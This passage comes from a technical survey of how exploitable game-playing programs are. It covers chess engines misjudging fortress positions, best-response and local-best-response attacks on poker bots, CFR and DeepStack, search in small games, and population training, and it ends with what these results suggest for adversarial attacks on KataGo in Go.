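They then tested the program on positions it had not trained on. It got 88% right if it had trained on variations of them. When they removed Penrose's position and all its variations from the training set, it got only 12% of those right. KataGo likewise kept losing to kinds of ring it had not trained on.

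Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players. All ten share one network, and an extra input tells it which player it is. Nine of them got a reward for placing their pieces on different squares from the others as well as for winning. On a puzzle, every player searches separately, and a rule picks one player's answer by comparing their search results. Here is how the team did on the Penrose set and two collections of puzzles that had confused engines:

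| Test set | AlphaZero | Diverse team | At least one player right | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose set (53) | 45% | 50% | 55% | 32% | 57% |
| Challenge set (15) | 30% | 42% | 53% | 47% | 51% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66% | 78% | 84% | 74% | 88% |

AlphaZero and each player in the team searched 100 million times per position, and Stockfish had 20 minutes. The team's gain on the Penrose set was two or three positions, and its strongest player did just as well alone. The result on the 200 Talkchess puzzles is more convincing, since the strongest player alone solved 68% of them. The players often found solutions that the selection rule did not pick. Zahavy and colleagues trained only one team of this size, so another team might do better or worse.

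Stockfish improved greatly between versions 8 and 15 but still got more than 40% of the Penrose set wrong. Crystal, a modified Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, got only 58% right. Alpha-beta search solved Plaskett's puzzle because a broad enough search will find the mate. A fortress has no mate to find, so search doesn't have the same advantage there.

### Newer chess engines

Most of these results are for engines from 2021 to 2023. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer that Leela has since adopted, which added more than 100 Elo points and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Those ratings don't measure how well the new Leela would do on Plaskett's puzzle, Penrose's position or Fluri and colleagues' checks, so it is unclear which of the old failures remain.

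There is some evidence that transformers help with fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, using an earlier transformer, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish rated the position as +7 in its own favour after examining 11 billion nodes, and its rating stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A rating of +3 normally means a more than 99% chance of winning.

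### Whether an opponent could reach these positions

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find positions KataGo gets wrong but could not lead it into them. Chess puzzle composers can place the pieces wherever the puzzle requires, without having to reach the position through play. Even if an engine misjudges a type of position that does arise in games, a particular opponent may not be able to produce it, as with the gift adversary against the 2022 KataGo network.

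Zhou and Riis distinguish champions from experts. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, if necessary by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play mostly trains engines to be champions, but set positions test whether they are experts, so an engine could fail every test in this section and still be a champion. KataGo is neither, because the cyclic adversary beats it from an empty board.

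Fluri and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often serious errors might arise by chance. With 400 nodes, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 0.03% of positions. If that rate held for 40 moves in a game, about one game in 80 would contain such an error. The positions came from human games, so the rate in Leela's own games could be different, and an opponent that knew which positions to aim for might make it much higher.

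People have steered chess engines into positions they misjudge. Zahavy and colleagues mention a 2008 game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by blocking the position and offering material until the engine overreached. They add that such wins became rarer as engines improved. Leela's fortress shows that a strong engine could still badly misjudge a position reached through ordinary moves by both sides. But that was a single game, and Leela was defending a lost position, not searching for a repeatable weakness in Stockfish.

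## Games in which exploitability can be measured or closely estimated

A best response covers the whole game from the first move, unlike a test on a set position. In some card and dice games, researchers can compute one exactly and then measure whether more search or a different training method makes a program less exploitable.

### An exact best response

Kuhn poker has only three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Both players put one chip in the pot and get one card each, and either may then bet one more chip. Suppose the first player always bets with the king, never with the queen, and bluffs with the jack in a share b of cases. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding gains nothing further. Calling wins 3 chips against the jack and loses 1 against the king, for an average gain of

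(3b − 1) / (b + 1)

The second player's best response is to always call if the bluffing rate b is above 1/3 and always fold if it is below. At exactly 1/3, calling and folding do equally well, so knowing the rate doesn't help the second player.

A full best response repeats this calculation at every information state, which is everything a player has seen so far in the game. The calculation works backward from the end of the game and weights each hidden card by how often the opponent would have played the same way with it. Kuhn poker has 12 information states. Limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 10^14 decision points, and researchers have computed exact best responses for it too. In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which raises the number above 10^160, not far below the number for Go.

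### Poker programs more exploitable than folding every hand

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), Lisý and Bowling used a lower bound on exploitability, which they call local best response, for no-limit hold'em. It takes far less computation than calculating exploitability exactly.

In the two-player game, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before the deal, one player puts in a fixed amount called the big blind and the other puts in half of it. A player who folds every hand therefore loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand.

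Local best response plays against the program under test as follows:

1. At the start, it treats all the private hands the program could have as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of every hand by the chance that the program would act that way with it, then rescales the total to 1. For this it has to query the program's strategy, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary queries KataGo's network.
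3. On its own turn, it compares several bets. It assumes that the program may fold at once, but that otherwise nobody bets again.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain, and folds if none is positive.

The expected gain from a raise of a is

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

Here P is the pot, c is the cost of calling, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10, calling costs nothing, and a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time. If w is 30%, the bet gains 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5. Checking with a 40% chance of winning gains 4, so local best response bets.

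This is legal poker, so on average it can't win more than the true best response would.

| Program | Big blinds lost per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 3.30 |
| Always folding | 0.75 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, where the winning margin in every match among the top three was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Although Slumbot placed higher, it lost more to local best response than Act1 did.

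All four programs had solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Hyperborean 2014 lost its 4.79 big blinds to bets that its own simplified game included, so the loss came from grouping hands. More computation on the same simplified game would probably not have helped much, since such programs had already nearly solved it.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that didn't group cards but planned for only four actions. An exact best response limited to those actions won just 0.09 big blinds per hand against it. Local best response lost 0.54 under the same limit, so a program can beat local best response and still be exploitable. When allowed other bet sizes, local best response won 2.40.

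The bound also depends heavily on small choices in the attack. Against Hyperborean 2013, an attack that bet from the first round won 0.62 big blinds per hand, while one that waited until the third round to bet won 5.06. Betting early made the program fold before it had put much money in the pot.

### Counterfactual regret minimization and DeepStack

Most strong poker programs of the time used counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. Two strategies play each other repeatedly, and for each action a at each information state I, the method keeps a running total called regret:

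R(I, a) = Σ q(I) × [v(a) − v(I)]

The sum runs over all rounds so far. v(a) is what the action would have gained, v(I) is what the current strategy gained, and q(I) is the probability of reaching I if the player had tried to get there. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret.

In the Kuhn example, suppose the first player bluffs with every jack and the second player calls half the time with the queen. Calling gains 1 chip on average and the current strategy gains 0.5, so calling has positive regret and folding has negative regret. The second player now always calls, so the first player has a reason to bluff less. The strategies keep changing, but in two-player zero-sum games their average converges to an equilibrium, as in fictitious play.

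DeepStack applies CFR during play instead of solving a simplified game beforehand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe how it solves a small part of the game again at every decision, starting from the actual cards and bets. Beyond a certain depth, a neural network estimates the value of each possible hand. They prove that the resulting exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

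where ε is a limit on the network's error, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ are constants of the game. More computation shrinks only the second term. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers just a few bet sizes, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the program that played.

Local best response lost at least 0.38 big blinds per hand to DeepStack in every setting. Moravčík and colleagues say this doesn't prove that DeepStack is flawless, and the four-action program is a good reason for caution. But the same attack won several big blinds per hand from earlier programs, so DeepStack was much harder to exploit in this way.

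Results against people are a poor substitute for exploitability tests. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 0.49 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands, about ten times what professionals consider a good margin. In 2015, a team of professionals beat Claudico, an older kind of program, by 0.09 big blinds per hand. Local best response won more than thirty times that from similar programs, so the professionals probably won only a small part of what they could have won from Claudico.

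### More search in three small games

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measured exact exploitability as the amount of search increased. The researchers used tree search with the same PUCT rule as KataGo but no neural network. They gave every move the same prior and estimated values by playing randomly to the end of the game. To get a fixed strategy, they ran the search 20 times at each information state and averaged the share of visits each move received. They then computed the best response to that strategy.

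| Game | Information states | Random play | 20 simulations | 1,000 simulations | Fall from 20 to 1,000 | CFR, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 0.458 | 0.297 | 0.170 | 43% | 0.008 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 2.374 | 2.112 | 1.517 | 28% | 0.096 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.781 | 0.729 | 0.570 | 22% | 0.022 |

(A simulation is one step of search. Leduc is a slightly larger poker game with a shared card, and Liar's Dice is a bluffing game about hidden dice. The games use different payoffs, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

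Searching fifty times as much lowered exploitability in all three games but left it about 16 to 25 times as high as with CFR. As the search grows, it increasingly concentrates its visits on one action, whereas an equilibrium strategy often has to mix actions, such as by bluffing a third of the time. The search also samples possible hidden cards and plans as if each sample were known to be correct, so it can rely on choices that would require seeing the opponent's hand.

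Changing the search rule can reduce exploitability more than searching longer. In the same study, a language model wrote a rule that was less exploitable in Kuhn poker with 50 simulations than PUCT was with 1,000. But in Leduc, the new rule's exploitability at 1,000 simulations was 0.95, about ten times CFR's.

### A stronger test than head-to-head play

*Legends of Code and Magic* is a card game built for AI competitions, and its champion, ByteRL, plays without search. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) describes a program that samples the opponent's possible cards, compares plans for a whole turn, and scores the results with a network. The program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL when it treated all the cards the opponent could have drafted as equally likely.

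Rubin then trained an attacker against each program until its win rate stopped rising. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the search program, although the two programs were almost even head to head. If the game favors neither side, the lower bounds on exploitability are about 0.40 for ByteRL and 0.12 for the search program.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the search program knew which cards were in its opponent's deck during the attack tests, but not when it scored 50.5%. It was therefore probably somewhat stronger than ByteRL in the attack tests. With 64 sampled card arrangements instead of 16, the attacker's win rate rose to 69.3%. Rubin ran only one attack per program, so chance could explain this increase, though it is less likely to explain the 28-point gap.

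### Training against many opponents

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) start with a small set of strategies and play them all against each other. The method then finds an equilibrium mixture of these strategies, trains a new strategy to beat the mixture, adds it to the set, and repeats. PSRO would approach an equilibrium if the training always found an exact best response, but a neural network may miss it. AlphaStar's league used a related idea with a much larger population.

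In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019), Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues trained a strategy directly against its worst-case opponent. They proved that its exploitability falls towards zero, and in four benchmark games it fell about as fast as with CFR. The method is close to Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, but with a perfect attacker at every step. This suggests that alternating attack and defence can work in principle, but nobody can compute the perfect attacker in Go.

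In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) used a simpler method, training one player against many opponents that were all learning to beat it. They measured exploitability by how long a new adversary had to train before it outperformed the finished player.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. New adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat players trained by self-play for 25 million steps. Training players against a population of 80 opponents nearly doubled the time an adversary needed, but took about 80 times as much computation as self-play. With enough training, adversaries still beat these players on average. Against the self-play players, adversaries got worse on average after about 20 million steps, apparently because their training was unstable.

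Results were better in Simple Push, where one player tries to find a target that only the other knows. Training against two opponents was enough to make the player much harder to exploit, and using more, up to 16, did no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, rather than how many positions.

Simple Push also shows that irrelevant information can create a weakness. The standard attack failed at first, but it succeeded after Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other any of 50 signals. The signals had no effect on the game, and a perfect player would ignore them.

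### Simpler self-play and Stratego

Low exploitability may not require specialized methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports exact exploitability for more than 7,000 training runs in five games that are large for such calculations. Deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, CFR and double oracle (the family that includes PSRO) did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods, which play games and increase the probability of actions that did better than expected.

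This is good evidence that self-play doesn't always need a population to avoid exploitable strategies. But it compares methods only with one another, so the best one can still be exploitable.

Stratego is far too large for exploitability to be computed exactly. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) aimed for an equilibrium without searching during play. Training penalized the program for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once its play settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference, and the process repeated. DeepNash played at a high level, but the best humans remained stronger.

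*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach used for Ataraxos, a program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Early in self-play, Ataraxos makes large changes to its strategy under a strong penalty for extreme play, and both the changes and the penalty shrink later. This damps the cycles in which each version just counters the last. During a game, Ataraxos also samples the pieces its opponent might have and adjusts its strategy for the current move.

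Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to play the 20 games, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and could look for weaknesses between games. The series was therefore a better test than a single match, but Niemeijer scored only 15%, so it gives no useful lower bound on exploitability. A trained adversary would be a much harder test for Ataraxos, as it was for KataGo.

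### Mapping failures in simulated football

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* applies MADRID, its method for finding situations in which a program fails, to TiZero, which plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each cell, stores one situation per reference program with the ball in that cell. The reference programs include other versions of TiZero. MADRID repeatedly alters a stored situation and estimates TiZero's regret, meaning how much better the reference program would do there. The altered situation replaces the one stored for its cell if its regret is higher. The stored situations map TiZero's failures across the pitch, including one that involves the offside rule.

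MADRID can find TiZero's mistakes using a reference program that is weaker overall, but it can't find a mistake that every reference also makes. For this reason, a Go version of MADRID that used only KataGo networks from before December 2022 as references would probably miss the ring weakness. The original cyclic adversary would be a much better reference, but it would be available only after someone had found the attack.

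### What carries over to Go

The results for search in small games don't apply directly to Go, where perfect play doesn't require randomizing between moves. KataGo could be completely predictable without being exploitable, as long as its moves were correct.

Local best response doesn't transfer easily to Go either. In poker, it estimates a hand's value by dealing the remaining cards and assuming no more bets. A Go version could assume that both players pass after the next move and then count the score. That might find the pass attack, but it wouldn't help find an attack that takes a hundred moves to surround a ring of stones. Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero generalizes local best response by replacing the fixed assumption with learning and search, which is why it takes so much more computation.

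Calculating exploitability exactly on a tiny Go board would avoid that problem but would probably miss the weakness to cyclic attacks, because even the smallest boards on which the known attacks work are far too large to solve.

DeepStack's error bound depends on the largest error its network makes, so a low average error doesn't guarantee low exploitability. When KataGo rates a dying ring of stones as almost certainly safe, its error is close to the largest possible. Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's main networks on 11 million random poker situations, including many that good players would never reach, and used a solver to calculate the answers. In Go, random positions would rarely contain such a ring, and no solver could label most of those positions.

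It is also unclear whether methods that damp cycling would fix KataGo, because its mistakes look more like a failure to learn rare shapes than a result of cycling between strategies. Training against a large population of adversaries would address rare shapes more directly, if the adversaries found different attacks. If each adversary used as much compute as the average attack in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, 80 of them would take about 45,000 GPU-days, more than KataGo's May 2024 network took to train. Nobody appears to have tried this, or any of the equilibrium methods, on a Go program as strong as KataGo.
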